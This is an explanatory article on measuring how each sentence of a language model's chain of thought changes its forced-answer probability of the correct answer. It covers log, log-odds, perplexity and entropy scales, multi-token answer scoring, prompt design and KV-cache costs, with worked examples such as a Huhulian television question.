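# Measuring how each reasoning step changes a language model's probability of the correct answer

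## What is measured and why

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A researcher who knows the correct answer can cut that reasoning off at any point, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the correct answer. If the researcher repeats this after every sentence, the differences between consecutive probabilities show how each sentence changed the model's chance of answering correctly without further reasoning.

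*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the Huhulians, a made-up people, along with a language model's four-sentence solution. Thirty per cent of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The correct answer, from five options, is (D), 7.2%. The table below goes through the solution sentence by sentence, using invented probabilities to show what such a measurement looks like.

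| Text the model has so far | Probability of (D) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.25 |
| + 30% own at least one television | 0.25 |
| + 24% of that 30% own at least four | 0.33 |
| + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2% | 0.97 |
| + the answer is (D) | 0.99 |

Random guessing among five options would be right with probability 0.20, and the model starts barely above that. The first two sentences mostly repeat the question. The multiplication accounts for nearly all of the increase in the probability of the correct answer, which is already close to 1 before the last sentence names option (D).

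Here, each sentence of the reasoning is one *step*. A *prefix* is the question plus the reasoning up to the end of a given step, and the *reference answer*, y\*, is the answer known in advance to be correct. The researcher adds a short *answer prompt* to the prefix, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and looks up the model's probability of y\* immediately after it. This is the *forced-answer probability*, or F. The *answer curve* plots F over the steps.

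### Token probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. For example, a 12-word German title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens.

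At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

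The distribution covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens the software never picks. Option (D) therefore has a probability after every sentence of the Huhulian solution, even where the model would have chosen (B).

A letter is usually a single token, but an answer such as "7.2%" may take several. The probability of a longer answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Jurafsky and Martin point out that multiplying enough probabilities together causes underflow, meaning that the product becomes too small for the computer to represent. Adding logarithms avoids this. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which sum to −1.02, and *e* to the power −1.02 is about 0.36. A log-probability of 0 means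 certainty, and lower values mean the answer is less probable.

### Scoring an answer the model did not write

A researcher can measure the probability of the reference answer even when the model doesn't produce it. The technique, called *teacher forcing*, comes from training. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a model in training always receives the true preceding text at each position, regardless of what it would have predicted. In testing, the researcher likewise supplies the answer token by token and records the probability the model assigned to each token.

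*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents a software library for testing language models, gives the procedure:

1. Put the answer's tokens after the input text, leaving off the last one, since nothing needs predicting after it.
2. Run the model once on the whole string.
3. At each position where an answer token comes next, take the log-probability of that token.
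4. Add these up.

For a reference answer made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the result is

log F = log P(y₁ | prefix, prompt) + log P(y₂ | prefix, prompt, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | prefix, prompt, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

A single run is enough to score a given text because the model computes its predictions for all positions in parallel. Generating an answer takes longer because it needs one forward step per token, rather than one for the whole string (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025).

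Teacher forcing can supply the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model being tested need not have written either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this with 231 arithmetic traces. At each boundary between steps, it feeds the trace so far to three receiving models and asks each for an answer. Each measurement therefore depends on both the text and the model, since a sentence that greatly helps one model may not help another that could already work out the same information.

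### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A *chain of thought*, or *trace*, is the text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons a trace might help. Each extra token adds computation before the answer, and a trace lets the model break a hard problem into manageable parts.

A chain of thought does not always improve a model's accuracy. With the 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues tested, it raised accuracy on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%, made almost no difference on easy school science (96% either way), and lowered accuracy on a text-completion task from 71% to 66%. These overall accuracies show that something in the traces helped on one task and hurt on another, but not which part of the trace was responsible.

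A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write such traces at length. Jurafsky and Martin list this as a fourth stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and match human preferences. In this stage, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct outputs on mathematics, logic puzzles and other multi-step problems with a clear right answer. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ-32B are early examples. *Think or Not?* (2025) notes that these models often separate the trace from the answer with special markers, which gives the researcher a convenient place to cut.

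Reasoning traces have become much longer. The traces in the 2023 experiments averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. According to Bachmann and colleagues, reasoning models regularly generate 128,000 tokens on difficult mathematics questions before they answer. Anyone can check four sentences by eye, but readers need another way to find the parts that mattered in a trace as long as a book.

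### The question, and what it is confused with

The measurement shows only whether a step raises the probability this model assigns to the known answer. Several other numbers look much like F and are also computed once per step, but they measure different things.

One can, for instance, measure how predictable the words of the reasoning are. *EvalQReason* (2026) averages the next-token distributions over all the tokens in a step and compares the averages of neighbouring steps, treating a large difference as a sign of drift or contradiction. This comparison doesn't use the reference answer, and a step's wording can easily be predictable even when the step makes no progress toward that answer. For example, the opening sentence of the Huhulian solution is highly predictable because the question already contains it, but the table shows no change in F after that sentence.

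Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether a model's answer is right without access to the correct answer. It scored each method by how often it ranks a correct response above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, perplexity (a standard measure of how unlikely an output's tokens are under the model) scored 53%. Averaging the answer probabilities after each step, with more weight on later steps, scored 76%.

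Even that better score differs from F, because it tracks the probability of whatever answer the model ends up giving. This suits a method meant for questions with no answer key. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also compare the answer after every sentence with the model's final answer, and state that verifying correctness is not their goal. The two curves coincide when the model's final answer matches the reference answer and separate when it doesn't.

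In a second version of the solution to the Huhulian question, Lanham and colleagues had another model plant a mistake, changing the 24% to 20%. The original model continued from there, calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose (C), 4.67%. Over that trace, one would expect the probability of (C) to rise and that of the correct answer, (D), to fall. The rising curve would then show movement toward a wrong answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) criticises earlier approaches for conflating the true answer, the answer the model eventually generates, and the probabilities it gives to the possible answers at a particular moment.

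F also differs from a judgment of whether a step is correct, though the two are easy to confuse. That judgment comes from a person or from a second model, called a verifier. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, given that all the earlier ones are, and the score for the whole trace is the product of these estimates. Any competent verifier would accept the sentence saying that 30% of Huhulians own a television, although that sentence does not raise F. Writing "it must be (D)" without giving a reason would probably raise F a good deal, but a verifier should give it a low score. *Drop the Act* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Forced answers show whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, but not whether the written premises entail the answer or whether the visible steps caused the model's internal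 computation.

### Where the method came from

Forcing a model to answer from a cut-off reasoning trace began as a test of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a written trace reflects what actually produced the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and checked whether the model already gave the same answer as after the complete trace, whether or not it was correct. To find failing steps without human labels, Ton, Taufiq and Liu scored each step by the information it adds about the correct answer in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024). *Think or Not?* (2025) moved to long traces, plotting QwQ-32B's probability of the correct answer across whole traces on several benchmarks. The technique was common by 2026, when *Reasoning Theater* forced one-token answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. *Large Language Models Decide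 Early and Explain Later* (2026), which credits the 2023 work, collected a fresh answer after every step to see how often the model's decision changed. *Drop the Act* checked forced answers against the reference answer at every step boundary, and for programming problems ran the forced code against test cases. In related work, Bachmann and colleagues, among others, let the model resume reasoning from the cut-off trace and count how often it ends up right, which measures the probability of a correct answer after further reasoning rather than when the model must answer immediately.

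### What a user hopes to learn

Bachmann and colleagues ask which parts of a chain of thought make it succeed or fail, and most people who plot an answer curve have a similar question. A step that raises the curve, like the multiplication in the table, may be where the model solved the problem. If a step lowers the curve, the reasoning may have gone wrong there, so the step is worth reading closely even if the model later recovered.

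Users also want to know when the answer was settled, partly because everything written afterwards adds time and expense. That depends on what "settled" means. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer at one step boundary from whether it still gives it at every later one. Suppose a model answers correctly when stopped after step 5, loses the answer at step 9, and has it back for good from step 20. The paper would call the answer available at step 5 but stable only from step 20. *Drop the Act* uses the first correct prefix and labels every later step performative, meaning that the model kept writing after the correct answer could already be extracted. In this example, it would treat the answer as settled at step 5, fifteen steps before it became stable.

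## Choosing the score to plot

A researcher can plot the readings from a trace as probabilities, logarithms or odds, and the choice can change which step seems to have mattered most. Write F(i) for the forced-answer probability after step i, and F(0) for the probability with no reasoning at all:

F(i) = P(y\* | question, steps 1 to i, answer prompt)

The *step gain* is the change in its natural logarithm over one step:

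gain(i) = ln F(i) − ln F(i−1) = ln [F(i) / F(i−1)]

The gain is positive if the step made the reference answer more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if the probability didn't change. A gain of 0.69 means the probability doubled.

The table gives invented readings for a four-step trace whose answer is a single token. The last column shows the *log-odds*, ln [F / (1 − F)].

| Step | F afterwards | Change in F | Step gain | Change in log-odds |
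|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.02 | | | |
| 1. Sets up the right equation | 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.92 | +0.95 |
| 2. Tries a method that doesn't apply | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| 3. Does the calculation | 0.60 | +0.56 | +2.71 | +3.58 |
| 4. Checks the result | 0.97 | +0.37 | +0.48 | +3.07 |
| Whole trace | | +0.95 | +3.88 | +7.37 |

The step gains add up to the total change from no reasoning to the full trace. Every intermediate term, such as ln F(2), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only ln F(4) − ln F(0) remains. Here the total is ln (0.97 / 0.02), or 3.88 before rounding, so the reasoning made the answer 48.5 times as probable.

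The same cancellation happens in the other two columns, so additivity is no reason to prefer logarithms. Because of it, the average step gain depends only on the first reading, the last reading and the number of steps, which makes it less informative than it looks. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) treats a low average change between adjacent steps as a sign of redundant reasoning, but splitting each step of the example in two would halve the average without changing a word of the reasoning.

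### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

Step 1 scores higher than step 4 on the log scale (0.92 vs. 0.48) but much lower on the probability scale (0.03 vs. 0.37). This is because the log scale measures ratios, and step 1 multiplied F by 2.5 while step 4 multiplied it by only 1.6.

Plain probability is the right scale for measuring how often the model would be correct if it had to answer now. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of the reference answer equals the expected success rate of a sampled answer. Step 4 therefore adds 37 correct answers per hundred attempts, and step 1 adds three. The average of F over many questions is also easy to interpret, because it is the expected accuracy.

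The probability scale shows changes near zero poorly. Step 2 appears as a change of only −0.01, though it cut the answer's probability by a fifth. A similar problem occurs in activation patching, a technique that replaces some of a model's internal values during a run to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that using probability as the metric can miss components with a negative effect, and shows that switching to another metric changes which parts of the input look important.

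Logarithms suit hard questions, where F may stay tiny for most of the trace while the model makes real progress. They work less well when F is already high, because no step can gain more than −ln F(i−1). A step starting from 0.60 can gain at most 0.51, and step 4 gained nearly that much. Logarithms can also exaggerate changes when F is very low. A step that raises F from one in a hundred million to one in a million gains 4.61, more than the calculation in the example did, although the model would still almost never answer correctly.

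Log-odds stay sensitive when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama-2 models avoid a word they have been told not to use, gives the example of a probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by 0.01, but the token's logit must rise by 9.22 if all the others stay fixed. The log-odds rise by the same amount. If x is the answer token's logit and s is the sum of the exponentials of all the others, the token's probability is F = eˣ / (eˣ + s). The odds F / (1 − F) are then eˣ / s, so the log-odds are x − ln s, and adding c to x adds c to them.

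In the example, the log-odds gain at step 4 (3.07) is almost as large as the gain at the calculation (3.58), because the chance of a wrong answer fell from 40% to 3%. Log-odds are useful for judging how confident the model is in an answer, but less useful for finding where it solved the problem, since a move from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts for about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.91.

Statisticians call a change in log-odds the *weight of evidence*. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) explains that, by Bayes' theorem, this change equals the log of the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The analogy with reasoning steps is loose, because a calculation such as 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 works out something that was already true and adds no new evidence.

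*Perplexity*, another scale in use, is *e* raised to minus the average log-probability per token. For a one-token answer it equals 1/F, so the values in the example are 50, 20, 25, 1.67 and 1.03. On this scale, step 1 ranks as the most important in the trace because it reduces perplexity by 30, while the calculation reduces it by 23.3. Ranking steps by changes in perplexity therefore mostly ranks movements among small probabilities.

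Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They advise computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, they most trust the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For single-token options this equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so for a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is D, one could plot ln P(D) − ln P(C). The difference can also grow because the wrong answer became less probable, so they suggest checking each answer separately. They favor the logit difference partly because a model's internal components add their contributions to the logits. This reason applies less clearly to whole sentences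 of reasoning, but their advice to compare scales still applies.

### Gain over the previous step or over the start

Some studies compare each reading with the no-reasoning start instead of the previous step. This gives the *cumulative gain*, ln F(i) − ln F(0), which is +0.92, +0.69, +3.40 and +3.88 for the steps in the example. Step 2 scores +0.69 although it made the answer less probable, because its score includes the gain from step 1. A helpful step can also have a negative cumulative gain. If F starts at 0.30, falls to 0.01 and then rises to 0.10 in one step, that last step has a gain of +2.30 but a cumulative gain of −1.10.

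This matters when the score is used to judge individual steps. In *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) define "information gain" as the cumulative quantity and label a step good if its score passes a threshold. However, they prefer a variant that also counts support for wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5, all four steps of the example would count as good under plain cumulative gain.

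Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the same problem in a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. One candidate step starts from a strong position and lowers the chance of eventual success by 0.05, while another starts from a weaker position and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by the chance of success after the step keeps the harmful step and discards the position from which the helpful one was taken. They estimate that chance by letting the model continue reasoning rather than by forcing an answer, but the arithmetic is the same. Their search ranks steps by the sum of the chance of success after the step and the change the step made, since a strong position is still worth continuing from.

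Cumulative gain is the better measure of how much the reasoning up to a given point has moved the model. It also makes models with different starting points easier to compare. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of evidence and measured how far the log-odds of the true verdict had moved from each model's starting forecast. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the effect of each piece, so a researcher who stores the raw readings can compute either the cumulative or the per-step gain later.

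### Answers of several tokens

When the reference answer has several tokens, ln F is the sum of their log-probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each of forty tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13.

Many researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens, m:

F_norm = exp[(1/m) ln F] = F^(1/m)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.95 in the example. *Inside-Out* (2025), which looks for factual knowledge that models hold but may not express, computes both the full product and this normalised version. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the normalised version, including for answers that follow the model's own reasoning.

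Within a single trace, the reference answer stays the same, so normalising by its length divides every step gain by the same number and leaves the signs and ranking unchanged. The choice matters when averaging over questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that sums are larger for longer answers, so those answers weigh more in the average. Dividing by length changes that weighting.

F_norm is not the probability that the model gets the answer right, and it can look high even when the model does no better than chance. Suppose "7.2%" splits into four tokens, and the model gives 0.1 to each digit and 0.99 to the decimal point and the percent sign. The full product is about 0.01, but the geometric mean is 0.31. The plain average of the token probabilities, another variant that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested, is 0.55. Most of that average comes from the decimal point and the percent sign,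 which are predictable from the format of a percentage.

Normalising can also over-correct when the candidates differ in length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular and plural verbs where one form took two tokens and the other took one. After early training, the two-token singular always had a higher average log-probability than the one-token plural, probably because the second half of a word is easy to predict from the first. For example, an answer with token probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.54. It therefore scores higher than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.50, even though the model would write it only about 30% of the time.

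Scalena and colleagues avoid the problem by reading only the next token after the answer prompt. This fails when two different answers share a first token, as "7.2%" and "7.5%" would if that token were "7". They therefore discard any trace in which a different intermediate answer has the same first token as the final one. These collisions occurred at an average rate of 9%.

None of these formulas helps when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Royer and colleagues found that information gain became less reliable as reference answers grew longer, a problem they link to programs and database queries. A single misplaced token can break a program that otherwise matches the reference, and they saw cases where the score rose steadily as the model worked toward a wrong solution. If the acceptable answers can be listed, such as "1/2" and "0.5", *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez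 I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy: add up their probabilities and take the gain of the total.

### Entropy over the candidate answers

*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's probability is over the possible answers. For candidates a₁ to aₗ after step i, it is

H(i) = −Σₖ P(aₖ | prefix, prompt) ln P(aₖ | prefix, prompt)

Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability. The entropy gain for step i is usually defined as H(i−1) − H(i), so a positive value means the model became more certain. This can be computed without a reference answer, so it does not show whether the model became certain of the correct answer.

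In a hypothetical run on the Huhulian question, the model starts with a probability of 0.20 on each of the five options, so its entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. A step containing a mistake then moves it to 0.96 on the wrong option (C) and 0.01 on each of the others. Entropy drops to 0.22, which looks like progress, but the step gain for the correct option (D) is −3.00. If the 0.96 had gone to (D) instead, entropy would have dropped by the same amount and the step gain would have been +1.57.

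Suppose the model's reasoning then identifies the mistake, and its probabilities move to 0.50 on (C) and 0.47 on (D). The correct answer, (D), is now 47 times as probable, but entropy has risen from 0.22 to 0.84, which looks like a setback.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy does not imply a gain for the correct answer. They also measured how often the two go together in sixteen models on four sets of questions. They correlated entropy with −ln F along each trace, so a positive value means certainty and correctness grew together. On grade-school mathematics, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained only to predict text, averaged −0.32, and the version further trained to follow instructions averaged +0.76. But further training did not guarantee a positive correlation. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had a correlation of +0.80 on the same questions and −0.77 on harder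 competition algebra, where it tended to become more certain as the correct answer became less probable.

Entropy can still be a good predictor of success. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had one model score competition-mathematics solutions written by others. Guo's entropy covers the whole vocabulary at each token of the answer, rather than a list of candidates. It fell consistently over solutions that ended correctly, and often stayed flat or rose over incorrect ones. The average log-probability of the true answer's tokens did not differ consistently between the two groups, and was often higher for the incorrect solutions. This is evidence against using the level of ln F to sort good traces from bad. But the correct and incorrect solutions came largely from different problems, whose answers may be easier or harder to predict as strings,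 so the comparison is weaker evidence about changes within a trace.

Like entropy, the probability a model gives its own final answer doesn't measure whether that answer is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked this probability as a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, worked on visual mathematics problems. The probability rose at a similar rate whether the final answer was right or wrong.

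### Checking the sign

The sign of a gain also varies between papers. *Think or Not?*, from May 2025, defines a "targeted information gain" for the correct answer. As printed, its equation 5 is the log of the probability before the step divided by the probability after it, which is negative when a step helps. The paper's entropy gain, in equation 4, is positive when uncertainty falls, so the two measures have opposite signs when a step makes the model surer of the correct answer. This doesn't affect the paper's plots, which show the correct answer's probability itself, but anyone who reuses equation 5 would need to flip its sign for helpful steps to score as positive.

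*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates reasoning about audio, describes information gain as a reduction in perplexity, but its printed formula is perplexity after a step minus perplexity before it. The paper later converts this gain to a score with 1 / (1 + e^gain), which decreases as gain increases, so helpful steps get higher final scores.

The simplest check is to put a known improvement into the printed formula. The table shows this check for step 3 of the worked example, where F, which started at 0.02, rises from 0.04 to 0.60.

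| Source | Formula | Value for step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | ln (after / before) | +2.71 |
| *Think or Not?* | ln (before / after) | −2.71 |
| Royer and colleagues | ln (after / start) | +3.40 |
| *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* | log-odds after minus log-odds at the start, in decibans (about 4.34 per natural-log unit) | +18.7 |
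| *Beyond Accuracy* | perplexity after minus perplexity before | −23.3 |

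## Taking the reading, step by step

To draw an answer curve for one question, a researcher does the following:

1. Give the model the question and save the trace it writes.
2. Split the trace into N steps.
3. Make N + 1 prefixes: the question alone, the question plus step 1, the question plus steps 1 and 2, and so on up to the complete trace.
4. After each prefix, insert the marker this model uses to end its reasoning.
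5. Add the answer prompt.
6. Run the model and add up the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens of the reference answer.
7. Store the result along with the position of the cut.

To take the reading after the second sentence of the solution to the Huhulian question, the researcher gives the model the question, the first two sentences of the solution, the end-of-reasoning marker and a prompt such as "Therefore, the final answer is (". The next token should be a letter, and the researcher looks up the probability of D.

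### Obtaining and splitting the trace

Scalena and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 traces per question, each with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. They saved the tokens instead of the text, which preserves the end-of-reasoning marker. If the marker is missing, the trace reached the limit before the model finished reasoning. Saving tokens also avoids having to re-encode a shortened text, which may split the last few characters into different tokens from those the model generated.

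They then dropped every trace where the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the correct answer's probability by less than 0.5. This filter suits a study of when an answer appears, but it removes flat and falling curves, so anyone measuring how common those are needs to keep all the traces.

Most choices about splitting concern the size of a step. Splitting by sentence locates a change fairly precisely, though Scalena and colleagues note that a model's answer may settle mid-sentence. The splitter has to ignore decimal points, or it will cut "7.2%" after the 7. Readings taken after every sentence can also fluctuate. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the forced answer to multiple-choice and numerical questions changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace.

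*Reasoning Theater* instead split traces into paragraphs, at blank lines. A paragraph is more likely to contain a whole calculation, and this method needs fewer readings, but the curve can't show which sentence within a paragraph mattered. Blocks of a fixed number of tokens are evenly spaced, which helps when comparing models that write sentences of different lengths, but they cut through words and calculations.

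The model can also mark the steps itself. Royer and colleagues had it write a delimiter between steps, and Yu and colleagues asked for one statement per line, each a small logical improvement on the last. This makes splitting trivial, but the instruction also changes how the model reasons. Yu and colleagues typically got fewer than ten steps, so their results are weak evidence about the long traces that reasoning models write without such instructions.

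Sentences are a sensible default step size if the budget allows. A researcher can later add the gains from each sentence to get the gain for a paragraph, but splitting a paragraph's gain into sentences requires new readings.

### Closing the reasoning and asking for the answer

The end-of-reasoning marker differs between models. Qwen3 uses a closing tag, while gpt-oss switches from an "analysis" channel to a "final" one. Without the marker, a model may treat the answer prompt as part of its reasoning and continue from there. To measure F(0), the reading with no reasoning, Scalena and colleagues open and immediately close the reasoning section, so that F(0) and F(1) differ only by the first step. The models Yu and colleagues tested don't have a separate reasoning section, so the answer prompt directly follows the cut.

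The table shows the prompts from four studies.

| Study | Step | Text added after the cut | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Sentence | End marker, then `Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{` | Probability of the first answer token |
| *Reasoning Theater* | Paragraph | End marker, then `{ "answer": "` | Relative probabilities of A, B, C and D |
| *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, multiple choice | Sentence | End marker, then `{"answer": "` | Most probable letter |
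| The same study, numbers | Sentence | End marker, then `\boxed{` | Most probable token |
| Yu and colleagues | Line | `Final Answer:` | Relative probabilities of the options |

A good prompt makes the answer the only natural continuation. The two studies that use `"answer"` told the model at the start to reply in that format, so the forced opening matches what the model would have written anyway. *Reasoning Theater* chose the wording that most often made the model give a letter immediately.

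"Final Answer:" constrains the next token less, because a space, a line break or a parenthesis could follow it. Many tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a leading space. A researcher who scores the wrong one gets a low F even when the model gives the answer a high probability.

The value of F after the last step is a simple check for such mistakes. It should be close to 1 if the model's own final answer was correct. A much lower value suggests a format mismatch, such as scoring "D" when the model is likely to write "(D)".

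Readings from the middle of a trace are harder to check. A model's input seldom contains reasoning that stops at "0.24 × 0.3 =" and is followed immediately by a request for the final answer. When it does, the model has to finish the calculation without writing anything down, or guess, so a low F there may reflect the interruption rather than a flaw in the reasoning. Ending each step at a sentence boundary helps, but a step that ends with "Now multiply the two percentages" still leaves the calculation undone.

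*Reasoning Theater* found signs of this problem in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared forced answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted that answer much better than forcing did. The researchers attribute this gap to cutting the reasoning off abruptly. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were calculating when the reasoning was cut off, and so produced answers that only looked plausible.

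Scalena and colleagues point out that the answer prompt pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have continued deliberating, so even a well-placed cut affects the measurement. The same prompt should therefore follow every prefix, and repeating the measurement with a different wording can show whether the curve depends on the prompt's wording.

### Scoring letters

Multiple-choice letters are the easiest answers to score, since each is usually one token and the alternatives are known in advance. But with four options, a model can reach 0.25 by guessing.

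A researcher can use the letter's probability directly or, as *Reasoning Theater* and Yu and colleagues do, divide it by the total for all the options. Dividing compares the options with each other and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose D has a probability of 0.03 and A, B and C have 0.01 each. D's share is then 0.50, although the model would write D only 3% of the time. If the next step makes the model more likely to answer and multiplies all four probabilities by ten, D's share stays at 0.50 while its raw probability rises to 0.30, a step gain of 2.30.

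The share better measures which option the reasoning favors. The raw probability, which is the F defined earlier, also changes with how likely the model is to answer in the expected format. Storing the raw probability of every option makes it possible to compute both.

Some software returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens. *Reasoning Theater* recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the top 20 tokens. A token outside the top 20 has a probability below 0.05, but that probability could be 0.04 or one in a billion, so a researcher cannot calculate a step gain when the letter's score is missing.

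### Scoring numbers

Numeric answers are harder to guess, so a rise in F is stronger evidence of progress, but they often take several tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* avoids this problem by using only questions whose correct answer is a single token. Longer answers lead to the first-token collisions that Scalena and colleagues had to screen out.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-14B eventually answered 49 to a competition problem. The first token of that answer, "4", also began several earlier answers, including 420, 406, 40 and 44. The rate of such collisions depends heavily on the task and the model. It was at most about 1% on multiple-choice science questions and 11–12% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For Gemma 4 on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, it reached 57%. Gemma sometimes wrote its final answer as a whole calculation, such as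 21+56−7=70, which starts with the same token as an earlier guess of 21.

Scoring the whole answer prevents most of these collisions. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.90 and then "9" only 0.02, the probability of 49 is just 0.018. But 49 is also the beginning of 490, so the researcher should also score whatever ends the answer, such as the closing brace in `\boxed{49}`.

A correct answer can also have more than one form. Suppose a step lowers the probability of "1/2" from 0.60 to 0.10 and raises that of "0.5" from 0.10 to 0.60. If only "1/2" is counted, the step has a gain of −1.79, even though the model is as likely to be right as before. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.70 before and after the step, so the gain is zero.

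To find the forms a model uses, a researcher can collect its answers and use a program to check which are mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Scalena and colleagues use the Math-Verify library, which treats 3/2 and 1.5 as equal and can match the same fraction written with different typesetting commands. They compare answers with the model's own final answer, but the same check works against a reference answer.

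Royer and colleagues sample many solutions, keep the distinct correct answers, and at each step use the probability of the highest-scoring one instead of the sum of their probabilities. For two forms, the logarithm of the highest probability is at most 0.69 below the logarithm of the sum. The sum is preferable when the forms don't overlap, because it is the probability of giving any of the listed correct answers. If the score leaves out the end of the answer, the probability of "0.5" includes that of "0.50", and adding them counts the second form twice.

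### Scoring free text

Free text usually has too many acceptable wordings to list. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* handled this problem for search queries by having the model write out a complete query after each sentence. The researchers converted the queries into vectors and treated two as the same if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the vectors point in the same direction, was at least 0.9. This method shows whether the query changed, but it doesn't give the probability of a correct one.

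When the answer is a program, the natural check is to run it against tests. A single program generated at each step only passes or fails, so estimating a probability requires generating several per prefix, which makes the method much slower.

### Choosing the scorer and storing the readings

The model that wrote the reasoning should also do the scoring when the goal is to measure how the reasoning affected that model. A different model is useful when the first model's probabilities are unavailable, or when the goal is to test whether the text helps another model. The end marker and answer format must then suit the scoring model.

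For each reading, the log-probability of every answer token is worth storing separately, along with the exact prompt and the model's preferred answer. The separate values show whether a jump came from the digits of "7.2%" or from the percent sign, which the total alone can't show. They also let a researcher switch between the scales described earlier without running the model again.

### The cost

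A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal results for a token don't depend on later tokens. Software can store these results in a KV cache and reuse them. One pass over the question and trace therefore computes the results needed for every prefix, and each reading then requires processing only the text added at the cut.

Royer and colleagues derive the number of tokens. With a question of q tokens, N steps averaging s tokens, and A candidate answers averaging m tokens, the model processes

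q + Ns + (N + 1)Am

tokens. The first two terms cover the question and trace, and the third covers the answers, with the extra 1 for the reading before any reasoning. For a 200-token question, 50 steps of 40 tokens and one 5-token answer, the total is

200 + 50 × 40 + 51 × 1 × 5 = 2,455

The formula leaves out the end marker and answer prompt. If these take ten tokens together each time, they add 510, for a total of 2,965. Without a cache, the model would read each prefix from the beginning. That would take 61,455 tokens before counting the end markers and prompts, about 25 times the 2,455 needed with a cache.

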